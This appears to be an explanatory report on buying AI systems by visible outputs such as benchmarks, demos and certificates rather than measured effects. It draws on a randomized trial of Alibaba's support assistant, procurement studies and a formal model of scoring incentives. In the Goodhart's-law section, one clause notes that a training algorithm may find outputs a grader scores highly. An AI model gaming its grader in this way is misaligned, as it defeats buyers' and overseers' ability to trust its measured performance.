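# Buying AI on Visible Outputs Instead of Measured Effects

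## What does it mean to judge AI by its outputs rather than its effects?

An organization buying an AI system can judge it by what the system produces or by what changes once people use it. These judgments can differ. A hospital's new software may write fluent clinical notes without changing patients' health, and a call centre's new assistant may draft courteous replies while customers keep making the same complaints.

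The *output* of an AI system is what it produces, such as a note, a draft, a score or an answer. The *outcome* is what happens afterwards to the people or work the output is meant to serve. The *effect* is the difference between the outcome with the system and the outcome there would have been without it. Buyers cannot observe an effect directly, because they cannot observe the same period both with and without the system. They see *legible artifacts*, which are things they can inspect, compare and file, such as a demonstration, a sample report, a certificate, a usage chart or a benchmark score (a system's result on a standard set of test tasks). These artifacts are cheap and quick to obtain, and they let a buyer compare rival sellers by the same standard. But many other things must go right for a good output to produce a good effect.

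### A support assistant, from model to effect

In 2023 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba used its Qwen language models to build an assistant for the staff who answer after-sales chats on Taobao, its main shopping platform. The assistant shows the agent a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed next step. The agent can send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a four-week trial in early 2024, in which Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents and withheld it from another 3,045. All the agents in both groups had been in the job for less than a year.

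Buyers of support software often see a score from a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared such simulated customers with real people. The simulated customers asked more questions and were politer, and tests that used them underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that success rates in the same experiment also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Two vendors who quote scores from different simulators could therefore differ by nine points even if their products are equally good. Trying several simulators helps, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that agreement among them cannot replace a check with people when the claim is about real users. According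 to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to screen its support agents and suggest changes, then evaluates those changes on business outcomes with real customers.

Good output has an effect only if somebody uses it. At Alibaba, 17.9% of the agents with access to the assistant never sent a suggestion, 6.2% used one in every chat, and the rate across all their chats was 21.5%. Agents used the assistant less when they were handling more conversations at once. Usage was also only loosely related to quality. Among the agents with the lowest previous ratings, it was 40.4% when the assistant's diagnosis matched the category the agent finally recorded, and 37.0% when it did not. Average usage rose during the four weeks, which would have looked encouraging on a chart, but that average included mismatched suggestions.

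Using the assistant then has to change the outcome. Access to it cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days averaged 38% and did not measurably change. Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules on what agents may do for a customer, which did not change. If the rules forbid a refund, the customer still doesn't get one, even when the agent's message is quicker and clearer.

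Ratings and repeat contacts are both *proxies*, measures used in place of the outcome that matters because they are easier or quicker to observe. Both are incomplete, since customers rated only about 15% of chats, and a customer who gives up is not counted as a repeat contact. A proxy is a *surrogate* only when evidence shows that an early change in it predicts the effect on a later outcome, but at Alibaba the ratings improved while repeat contacts did not change. Ni and colleagues count the better ratings as valuable in themselves, which is fair for a retailer that competes on service, but a buyer who wanted fewer unresolved complaints did not get them.

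The averages also don't show some of the damage. Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.283 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. The most likely reason, based on the chat logs, is that these agents spent more time in other conversations and answered more slowly. A buyer can catch such harm with a *guardrail measure*, which tracks a harm or cost that must not get worse, however much the main outcome improves.

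Support assistants can still be effective. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents and found that a conversational assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15%, while average customer satisfaction barely changed. The two assistants were much the same kind of tool but improved different things, and a buyer could hardly have learned this from samples of their text.

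### Why the comparison has to be with something

The last link, from outcome to effect, is the easiest to skip. Suppose a company gives some of its teams an AI assistant, and their repeat contacts fall from 40 to 36 per hundred chats. Managers credit the assistant with the whole drop. But over the same weeks, repeat contacts fell from 40 to 37 in the teams without it, perhaps because a delivery backlog cleared. The effect is the change with the system minus the change without it, or one fewer repeat contact per hundred chats. The teams without the assistant are the *comparison group*, similar cases handled without the system, which the company uses to estimate what would have happened anyway.

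Alibaba's own figures show how this goes wrong. Among agents who received the assistant, the average chat shortened from 534 seconds to 508, and ratings rose from 3.16 to 3.27. A manager with only those numbers would have reported a 5% time saving and a gain of 0.11 points. In the randomized comparison, the estimated saving was 1.1% and the estimated gain was 0.042 points. The raw averages weight agents and days differently from the trial estimates, so the gap between them is only a rough gauge of the error. Most of the agents had started four or five months earlier and were presumably still getting faster, and the trial weeks included the Lunar New Year. Raw figures can also understate the assistant's effect. The time needed to identify a problem fell by about 6% in the raw figures, while the trial estimate of the assistant's effect was a 7.9% reduction.

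For this reason the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* says before-and-after designs give "a weak estimate of the counterfactual", which is what would have happened otherwise. Random assignment gives a much stronger estimate. If chance alone decides who gets the system, the two groups should on average be alike in everything else, so the evaluator can attribute a difference in their outcomes to the system. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* notes that random assignment is easier with software than with most policies, because the organization controls who can log in and when. It also asks evaluators to describe the comparison group precisely, since "better than usual" means little without a record of usual practice.

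When a vendor quotes a trial, the result may be the effect of having access to a tool or the effect of using it. Alibaba's gain of 0.042 rating points is the effect of *access*, averaged over agents who used the assistant constantly, occasionally, or never. Ni and colleagues also report the effect of *use* among agents who used the assistant because they had access. They estimate that going from using it in no chats to using it in all of them raises ratings by 0.184 points. Both estimates are sound, but a buyer pays for access and will get close to the larger gain only if staff use the tool far more than Alibaba's agents did.

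### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine had this problem decades earlier. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) sorted the ways of judging care into structure, process and outcome. Structure covers the setting and tools, including equipment, staff qualifications and organization. Judging by structure assumes that good conditions lead to good care, a link Donabedian thought was often poorly established. Process is what doctors do, from taking a history to justifying a treatment. Outcomes include recovery, restored function and survival.

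He called outcomes, by and large, the "ultimate validators" of quality, but first gave reasons to handle them carefully. Factors other than medical care influence outcomes, so an investigator must hold those factors constant. Some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad outcome does not show where the fault lay. Judging the process of care is quicker, and more relevant if the question is whether a doctor practises properly.

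An AI vendor's artifacts fit fairly easily into this scheme as evidence of structure or process, but none of them measures outcomes. A certificate counts as structure, as a diploma does. A benchmark score does too, although it looks like a measure of performance. Donabedian distinguished the capacity to give good care from the care patients receive, and he noted that investigators might measure capacity with hypothetical test situations, which is what a benchmark does. Sample outputs from a sales demonstration also show capacity, while samples from the buyer's own live chats are evidence about process. A usage count is a *process measure*, which counts how often staff carried out a recommended step, regardless of the result.

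Donabedian also worried that assessors who work from files don't know whether they are "rating the record or the care provided." He cites a hospital whose pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65% of tissue scrapings, when the true figure was between 5 and 8%. An assessor who only checked that each file held a pathology report would have missed the error. This is a greater concern when software writes the record, because better notes can raise a score based on them while the care stays the same.

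His use of "outcome" differs slightly from the one here. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*, a paper on quality in epidemiology, gives his definition of outcomes as changes "that can be attributed to health care", so the definition already includes the cause. This report keeps outcome and effect separate, which makes it harder to assume what caused a change.

### First-order and second-order effects

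*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates an AI system's first-order effects, which are its immediate outputs, from its second-order effects, the longer-term outcomes and consequences that may follow when people use it. It adds a third order for broader changes in society. For example, whether an answer is accurate or toxic is a first-order question, and whether assistants improve the quality of work is a second-order one. In this scheme, benchmarking measures only first-order effects. Testing and validation can measure both first- and second-order effects, provided that evaluators carry them out in real use. Program evaluation, the kind of study that governments make of their policies, starts with second-order effects.

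They use "effect" more loosely than it is defined above. A first-order effect is an output, and a second-order effect can be any later outcome, whether or not anyone has established that the system caused it. For example, a survey in which staff report saving time concerns a second-order effect, but it has no comparison group to show whether the system caused the saving.

Research has concentrated on outputs. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 125 evaluation papers by type and found that 72 (57%) did benchmarking, while four (3.2%) measured real-world impact. The papers were chosen to represent the field, so these shares are approximate. The share for real-world impact may even be an overstatement, since one of the studies the paper presents as typical of that category looked at how helpful people perceived language models to be for mathematics.

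Second-order findings are also hard to apply elsewhere. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an evaluator's finding should hold only for the version, setting and uses examined. Alibaba's result comes from a 2023 assistant used by junior agents under Taobao's rules. A bank buying a 2026 model can use that result to decide what to measure, but can hardly use it to predict the model's effects.

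### What each method can establish

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) compares seven methods by when evaluators apply them, how long a period and how broad a range of impacts they cover, and whether they can show cause. The table below follows the paper's ratings and briefly describes what each method can establish.

| Method | What it can establish | When | Period covered | Scope | Shows cause? |
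|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Accuracy on standard tasks | Before deployment | Short | Narrow | No |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | Particular flaws and weaknesses | Before deployment | Short | Medium | No |
| Impact assessment | Intended purpose, expected benefits, foreseeable risks | Before development | Medium | Broad | No |
| Audit | Whether the system works as intended when auditors look | After deployment | Long | Broad | No |
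| Pilots and randomized trials | Whether the system changes outcomes | During staged rollout | Medium | Broad | Yes |
| Quality assurance | Whether work keeps to a set standard over time | After deployment | Long | Medium | No, unless combined with random holdouts |
| Performance measurement | Whether chosen indicators reach their targets | After deployment | Long | Medium | No |

Ho and colleagues give the single "yes" to experimental technique, but they state that causal inference requires a control group. A pilot in which one enthusiastic department tries the tool for a quarter has no such group, so it belongs with the before-and-after comparisons. Routine quality assurance can start to provide evidence of cause if the organization keeps a *holdout*, a small random share of cases handled without the system after rollout, and reviewers grade both sets of cases.

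The table also omits studies that build a comparison group statistically, without randomization, for instance by following teams that received a tool at different dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a staggered rollout like this. Such studies need more assumptions than a randomized trial, but they are far better than nothing, and the UK government's guidance recommends considering them when random assignment isn't possible.

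A method with a "no" in the last column can still be worth using. Red teaming, for example, may expose a rare and dangerous failure that a trial of average outcomes would miss. Problems arise when people use a method to answer a question it can't answer. Ho and colleagues describe the US Department of Homeland Security's business case for a system that picks out travellers and cargo for inspection. The department reported beating its target on every measure, including uptime, the number of shipment examinations and the value of narcotics seized. None of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms, or could show what inspectors would have found without the system.

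Under *pay-for-reporting*, a buyer pays a supplier for submitting data, whatever the results. Under *pay-for-performance*, the amount depends on scores, which may measure process, such as the share of chats in which agents used the assistant, or outcomes, such as the share of customers who had to write again. Public insurers have tried all of these with hospitals. Paying for outcomes is still different from paying for effects, because the supplier earns the same amount if repeat contacts would have fallen without the assistant.

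In a purchase, the choice of measure matters most at the *acceptance test*, the contractual test after which the buyer takes the product and owes payment. US federal procurement rules already require agencies to check that supplies meet the contract's requirements, so what agencies check depends on the contract. Ho and colleagues observe that organizations typically roll out a tool after user acceptance tests with no randomization, and they describe a case in Colorado where this would have been misleading. Staff who decide unemployment claims there liked an AI assistant for fact-finding, and results with it compared well with historical baselines, but a randomized trial found no time saved relative to the control group. An *outcome-linked acceptance test*, which a system passes only on a measured effect in the buyer's own setting, would have shown the lack of time savings before the buyer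 owed payment.

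## Why do buyers choose on what can be shown and filed?

Buyers rarely set a test that measures an AI system's effects, mostly because of how organizations buy things. A conscientious official who follows the rules can choose a system based on demonstrations, scores and certificates without ever seeing its effects.

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, a study presented at the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing. All seven cities apply the same purchasing rules to AI as to everything else, including pencils and school buses. In a full competition, the city publishes a request for proposals, vendors answer in writing, and a panel scores the answers. One procurement specialist described a panel of ten people who each gave every vendor between 1 and 15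 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The panel then met to compare scores and invited its top three vendors to give a live demonstration.

### The decision comes before the results

A buyer who has never used a system has no outcomes to judge it by. Vendors kept their AI systems behind a paywall, so the cities had to sign contracts before they could use them, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. After harms came to light, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. The commitment can also be long. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports an average length of seven years in a collection of more than 600 state AI contracts.

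Budgets add to the problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* describes a survey of 60 senior health system leaders by Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals. Of these leaders, 74% needed a return within a year to justify an AI investment, while 38% did not expect one for at least 13 months, so at least 12% needed a return sooner than they expected it.

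Timing can't be the whole explanation, because some organizations ignore outcomes even when they have them. The customs targeting system described above was already running when the Department of Homeland Security filed its 2020 business case for maintaining it. Federal budget rules require such a case every year for major IT investments but let each agency choose its performance measures. The department's measures also included the savings from retiring old equipment and the number of travellers refused boarding. Ho and colleagues point out that none of them measured timeliness either. A count of examinations or refused boardings goes up when a system wrongly flags people, so more false alarms could have improved the department's figures. The department could have counted the false alarms instead.

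Ho and colleagues found a similar gap at the Social Security Administration. In its performance plan, the agency aims to cut the average wait for a first decision on a disability claim to 215 days, partly through automation, but includes little about how accurate the automated steps are.

### Scores that stand up to a challenge

A public buyer must be able to defend its choice to the bidders it turned down. In US federal purchasing, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which considers whether the agency followed its published criteria and judged the bids reasonably. Scores on written proposals give the agency a better record for that review than a forecast of how much a product would improve its work, because two honest evaluators can disagree about the forecast and have no document to settle the matter.

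Buyers also need criteria that let them compare vendors. Vendors told the cities how well their systems performed on their own private datasets, so city employees could not compare the vendors' accuracy figures. They could compare prices, security, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing software, and these were common criteria. Reviewers of ordinary software tend to assume that the programmers got it right, and reviews designed for such software did not usually cover whether an AI system worked at all, or whether it would still work on data unlike its training data.

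Little direct evidence shows that fear of protests drives AI buyers towards such criteria. The city employees instead said that standard procedures improve efficiency and prevent corruption. Most AI also reaches cities without any competition. Employees buy cheap tools with a purchasing card, use free ones, accept donations or adopt a contract that another government has negotiated. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans police used predictive software donated by Palantir. Because the software was free, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, and key council members did not know about it. If fear of protests were the main cause, buyers would look harder at results when nobody could protest, but in several of the cities, purchases outside the competitive process got less scrutiny of any kind.

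### Who buys and who lives with the result

The people who choose a system, the staff who use it and the public it affects are usually different people. Michigan's unemployment agency signed a contract in 2013 for a system that included automated fraud detection. Over the next two years, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud, and Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93%. The state expects the replacement to cost about $78 million over ten years. The people accused had no say in either purchase, and neither contract had a meaningful provision for an independent audit of performance.

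An employee who notices a problem may have no power to stop the purchase. Some city employees who ran AI reviews could not influence the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. An IT director in another city could stop a purchase because her city required AI products to pass the review. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she rejected the product.

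The organization may not be able to pass a loss back to the vendor either. For *Spending wisely*, Machirori and Studman (2024) interviewed 29 experts on AI purchasing in English local government, and some said that councils had no clear route to redress if a system did not work as intended. These cases make it plausible that buyers would measure effects more often if they bore the consequences, but cases alone don't show how much difference it would make.

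### Measuring effects takes staff

An evaluation needs staff to design it, collect the data and analyse the results. The US Treasury employs more than 100,000 people, and Ho and colleagues report that fewer than five of them work full time on evaluation. The 2018 Evidence Act requires federal agencies to publish evaluation plans. The commission behind the law had recommended letting agencies reserve a small share of programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left that out. The Department of Labor's plans listed 26 projects for 2023–24 and two for 2026.

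AI is almost absent from these plans. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and algorithms for screening travellers. Its 2025 evaluation plan covers none of them and does not contain the term "AI". Ho and colleagues found the same omission in the latest plans of seven other agencies, including the Departments of Justice, Labor, and Health and Human Services. The Department of Veterans Affairs does mention AI, but it plans to study how widely staff have adopted the technology.

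An agency may be evaluating AI even if its plan doesn't mention it. The Department of Labor took part in the Colorado trial of an AI assistant for unemployment claims, although its plan has nothing on AI. Still, the plans suggest that agencies seldom count AI among the things they most need to learn about.

Elsewhere, buyers choose on what can be shown and filed because they lack time or skill. Machirori and Studman found that English councils did not seem to have enough time or resources to examine what their purchases would lead to, and so relied heavily on suppliers' claims. In the US cities, a privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance statistics but could not tell whether the answers were good. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, contrasted buying AI with managing drinking water. A water company knows which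 contaminants to look for, how to detect them and what concentration is acceptable. Agencies buying AI often had no agreed standard for what to measure, how to measure it or what result was acceptable, so each had to work out its own.

### The vendor holds the evidence

Many public buyers ask vendors to document their systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, publishes a form for this called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data and performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public employees for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as word error rate, without giving a number. Some vendors gave a number but not the data behind it, as in "90% response accuracy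 based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used a public dataset.

A few vendors made claims about outcomes, and one promised that its product would cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That figure is closer to what a buyer wants to know than an accuracy score, but it is unproven without a comparison group.

Vendors said so little for several reasons. Many treated the form as marketing, since the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable list of products. They also feared that competitors would use public records laws to get anything they told a government. Some had built their product on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it. A stricter form would reduce the marketing, but vendors still couldn't provide facts they don't have.

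*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a widely used hospital model from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper reports that outside researchers measured the model's AUROC at 0.63, far below the advertised figure. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5.

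Buyers could ask for evidence in the contract. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were standard boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting duties. One well-written clause can give a buyer all the access it needs, but 5.3% comes to about 200 provisions, or slightly less than one per contract on average.

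Some contracts even forbid the buyer to test the product. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school one of the first academic licences for its new platform. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, but the draft licence barred it from any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the clause may have been boilerplate, or that the school may have had more leverage than it expected. A buyer who signed without reading closely would have given up the right to test whether the product worked. Current federal guidance would rule out such a clause when an agency buys AI for high-stakes uses, but private buyers have no such protection.

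Access does not determine who will evaluate a system. Four of the 19 city employees said that they or their colleagues did so, while seven thought that the vendor should. But a vendor has little reason to look for results that could lose it the contract. In one city, the vendor of a gunshot detection system supplied no results or advice on testing it, so staff developed their own measures.

### The wish to be seen adopting AI

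The law school and the start-up each wanted something they could get just by signing the licence, however well the product worked. The company would get a well-known customer and a press release, and the school could show that it was forward-looking.

Public bodies feel similar pressure. Some councils buy AI because they are under pressure to innovate, save money and not be left behind, according to Machirori and Studman's interviewees. The Open Contracting Partnership campaigns for better public purchasing, and in its *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, one of its researchers describes agencies under pressure to "get into AI". In the Qventus survey, 65% of health system leaders rated the pressure to put AI into operation at seven or more out of ten, though Qventus profits from such pressure and may have been inclined to look for it.

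Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The share using tools built into the electronic health record was 61%, up from the 32% that a study of those tools found for 2024. This rapid growth doesn't show why hospitals bought the tools. The most common use was software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, and hospitals may have bought it simply because their doctors asked for it.

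### How hospitals and companies check AI

Hospitals check much of the AI they use. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, 62.6% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2023 and 70.7% did so in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%, and in 2024, 58.1% monitored models after introducing them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems check more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas, which is consistent with limited staff and money being part of the reason some hospitals check less.

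These figures are weak evidence about effects. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) lists three activities that the national hospital survey counts as local evaluation: testing a model for accuracy on the hospital's own data, testing it for bias on the same data, and monitoring it after introduction. A hospital can do all three without comparing its patients with similar patients treated without the model. For example, it could confirm that its sepsis alerts are accurate and still not know whether they reduce deaths.

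Surveys that ask about evaluation more loosely report higher rates of it. In August 2026 the US health system UPMC (2026) announced that 92% of the organizations in a survey evaluated outside AI tools before using them, with methods ranging from formal test protocols to limited pilots and informal approaches. Only 25 executives took part, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a news report on the findings. In the Qventus survey, four in five leaders had difficulty measuring their return on AI, and 39% had no clear benchmark for performance or return. Both findings can be true, because a hospital can test every product before buying it and still be unable to tell what it gained.

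The evidence on private companies is more anecdotal. Ho and colleagues cite 2024 press reports that a leading US law firm tried an AI legal assistant for more than a year without rigorously measuring productivity. They also note that large technology firms routinely run experiments on details such as the colour of a button, but often introduce AI based on internal benchmarks and demonstrations. This weakens the argument from cost, since these firms already have the staff and software for experiments. Alibaba's trial of its support assistant shows that some firms do run experiments on AI.

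### Three theories of why appearances count

Social scientists studied this kind of behaviour long before AI. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that officials who govern from a distance have to simplify what they govern before they can see it, which he called making it "legible". His best-known example is German forestry, where officials from the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could count and tax. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did worse, because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil healthy.

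Applied to AI, Scott's theory predicts that buyers far from the work will prefer standard measures and overlook what front-line staff know, and that the damage will appear later in something nobody counted. Shared contracts are consistent with this: more than four in five of the state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari discuss went through a single cooperative purchasing programme, so officials in many states adopted terms that one lead state had negotiated. The evidence from cities fits the theory less well. In cities that left purchasing to individual departments, which are closer to the work, IT staff often did not know what AI their colleagues were using, while central review at least gave somebody a chance to ask questions.

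The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a different explanation in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders regard them as proper, which wins the organizations support whether or not the structures improve the work. When formal rules interfere with daily work, organizations keep the two separate and avoid inspecting results closely. If this theory applies to AI, review committees and forms should spread quickly, and failed reviews should seldom stop purchases. The city purchases that went ahead despite failed reviews fit this prediction. But a simpler explanation is that those reviewers lacked authority, since the IT director who had authority did use it.

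Michael Power, an accounting scholar, wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) about the spread of auditing in Britain. He observed that auditors who cannot easily judge a complex activity check the organization's control systems instead, and that their reports provide comfort even when they reveal little about the activity. His theory predicts that AI buyers will collect certificates about vendors' procedures. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC II reports, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data, and on certificates that a vendor meets an ISO standard. The GovAI Coalition's reviewers mainly check whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether it is accurate. Still, these documents are more than ritual, because data security matters in its own right, and both vendors and agencies said that FactSheets helped them begin more open conversations.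 One agency employee recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it.

The evidence for all three theories is thin. None of them was originally about AI, and the studies of AI purchasing rest on small groups of volunteers. Johnson and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, mostly in large cities, and interviewed them between December 2023 and June 2024, when many cities were only starting to write AI rules. The theories also predict similar results, with full files and few measured effects, but these could simply be because measurement is expensive. A better test would give buyers sound evidence of effects for free. If cost and secrecy are the main obstacles, buyers should start using the evidence to decide. Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests that many would file it and keep choosing as they did before.

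### When visible criteria are the right choice

A buyer can check a certificate in minutes and score a proposal in an afternoon, while a trial may take months. Every bidder answers the same questions, including a new company with no past customers. Published criteria also make corruption harder, because an official who wants to favour a friend's company has to sway ten separate scores instead of just announcing that the friend's product seems likely to work best. Measuring effects does not remove this danger, because somebody still chooses which outcome to measure and for how long.

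The choice between visible criteria and a trial depends partly on money. A trial is worth running if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. Kim and Kesari put the median state AI contract at about $1 million. Suppose a trial for a contract of that size costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of showing that the product is useless, early enough to save $800,000 in payments. The expected saving is $160,000, so the trial is worth running. For a $5,000 subscription with the same odds, the expected saving is at most $1,000, so it makes more sense to decide from a demonstration. This calculation leaves out any harm to the public, which would favour the trial, and the benefits lost while a good product is delayed, which would count against it.

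Visible criteria are also enough when the buyer needs a property of the product itself, such as encryption, or when users can see right away whether an output is correct. A clerk who checks a short transcript against the recording doesn't need a control group to find the mistakes. Buyers can also reasonably choose on a benchmark score if earlier studies have shown that it predicts the effect in similar workplaces, which would make it a surrogate for that effect. Visible criteria are a much weaker basis for choosing a system like Michigan's, where the contract was long, the agency couldn't easily see the errors, and other people bore the consequences.

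Price is a poor guide to how much risk a purchase carries. Cities exempt small purchases from review because they assume the most expensive projects carry the most risk, but the New Orleans police software was free. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its vendor. San José, which founded the GovAI Coalition, sorts purchases by risk instead. Its privacy office approves low-risk systems without delay. For high-risk systems, it requires a FactSheet and an impact assessment, followed by testing and continued monitoring. Chile's national digital agency tries out vendors' claims in a test environment before full deployment, according to the Open Contracting Partnership.

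## What happens when sellers and models are optimized for the measure?

A measure can be a fair guide to quality until money depends on it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to collapse once a government tries to use them for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

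Her wording is too strong, since some targets remain good measures, and it doesn't explain why a measure fails. A high score can mislead a buyer because the winner was partly lucky, because the vendor worked on the score instead of the product, or because a training algorithm found outputs that the grader scores highly. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, testing the winner again will expose luck, but a vendor that has prepared for the test will pass again.

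### Choosing the highest score

Suppose ten vendors bid, and the correlation between their scores and their true value to the buyer is 0.3. The buyer picks the highest score, which with ten bidders is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. When score and value are both measured in standard deviations from the average, a vendor's expected value is its score multiplied by the correlation. The winner's expected value is therefore 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be 1.39.

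Using the weak score is still better than choosing at random, which would gain nothing. But it leaves the buyer with nearly a one-in-three chance of getting a worse-than-average product, compared with less than 2% for the better score. Inviting more bidders is a poor substitute for a better measure. With a hundred bidders and a correlation of 0.3, the winner's expected value is 0.75, slightly less than with ten bidders and a correlation of 0.5.

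These figures assume that scores and values follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, that the bidders are independent, and that the correlation holds among these bidders. The last assumption can easily fail on a shortlist. If all the finalists built their products on the same language model, their benchmark scores may differ mostly by chance, even if the benchmark separates good products from bad ones across the whole market. The bell curve assumption fails if a few scores are wildly wrong, perhaps because test questions leaked into a model's training data, and the highest score is then the least trustworthy.

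The winner in this example disappoints only because the buyer picked it partly for its luck, since nobody tried to raise a score. Sellers can produce the same inflation without dishonesty. A vendor that tests ten equally good versions of its product and publishes the best result will, on average, report a score 1.54 standard deviations of test noise above the true score. A vendor that tests with several simulated customers can likewise quote the highest score. A fresh test of the chosen product removes this kind of inflation.

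### Paying for the score

Once vendors know how a buyer will score them, they can change what they work on. In their 1991 article *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a situation in which one party pays another for several kinds of work but can measure only some of them. Time spent on a measured task is not available for an unmeasured one, so paying more for the first draws effort away from the second. For example, paying teachers for test scores may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which standard tests don't capture. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract may not tie pay to the measured work, which helps to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage.

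This argument depends on the measured and unmeasured tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, paying for the measured task helps with both. For example, a vendor that cleans up its training data may improve both its benchmark score and its accuracy with customers.

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, in 1994, and George Baker, in 2002, studied how much a buyer loses when effort on different tasks raises the score and the value in different proportions. A simple version of their model uses three vectors, or lists of numbers, with one entry per task: the vendor's effort *e*, the value *f* to the buyer of each unit of effort, and the points *g* that each unit adds to the score. The buyer receives *f·e*, the sum of each effort multiplied by its value, and the score is *g·e*. Effort costs the vendor ½|*e*|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit on a task costs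 more than the last. The buyer pays a fixed fee plus *b* per point.

The vendor maximizes *b*(*g·e*) − ½|*e*|² by choosing *e* = *bg*, so it puts effort into each task in proportion to the points the task earns, whatever the task is worth to the buyer. The surplus (the buyer's value minus the vendor's cost) is then *b*(*f·g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². This is largest when *b* = *f·g*/|*g*|², where it equals (*f·g*)²/(2|*g*|²). Because *f·g* = |*f*||*g*|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, this maximum simplifies to ½|*f*|²cos²θ.

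If the buyer could direct the work, it would choose *e* = *f* and the surplus would be ½|*f*|². The best contract based on the score therefore achieves cos²θ of that surplus, or a quarter when θ is 60 degrees. The fixed fee only determines how the buyer and seller divide the surplus.

Suppose a hospital buys software that writes clinical notes. Each unit of the vendor's effort is worth 1 to the hospital if it goes into a clearer layout and 2 if it goes into catching missed allergies. The ideal is one unit of effort on layout and two on allergies, for a surplus of 2.5. If the score covers only layout, under the best contract the vendor puts one unit into layout and none into allergies, and the surplus is 0.5, or 20% of the ideal. If the score gives equal points for layout and allergies, the vendor has a reason to work on both, and the surplus rises to 2.25, or 90% of the ideal, even though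 the weights are still wrong.

The buyer must know the angle θ to find the best rate. A buyer who takes the score at face value would pay |*f*|/|*g*| per point, which is the right rate only when the angle is zero. The share of the possible surplus is then 2cos θ − 1, which falls faster as the angle grows than the share at the best rate.

| Angle between score and value | Share of possible surplus at the best rate | Share if the buyer pays as though the score were perfect |
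|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 25% | 0% |
| 75° | 7% | −48% |

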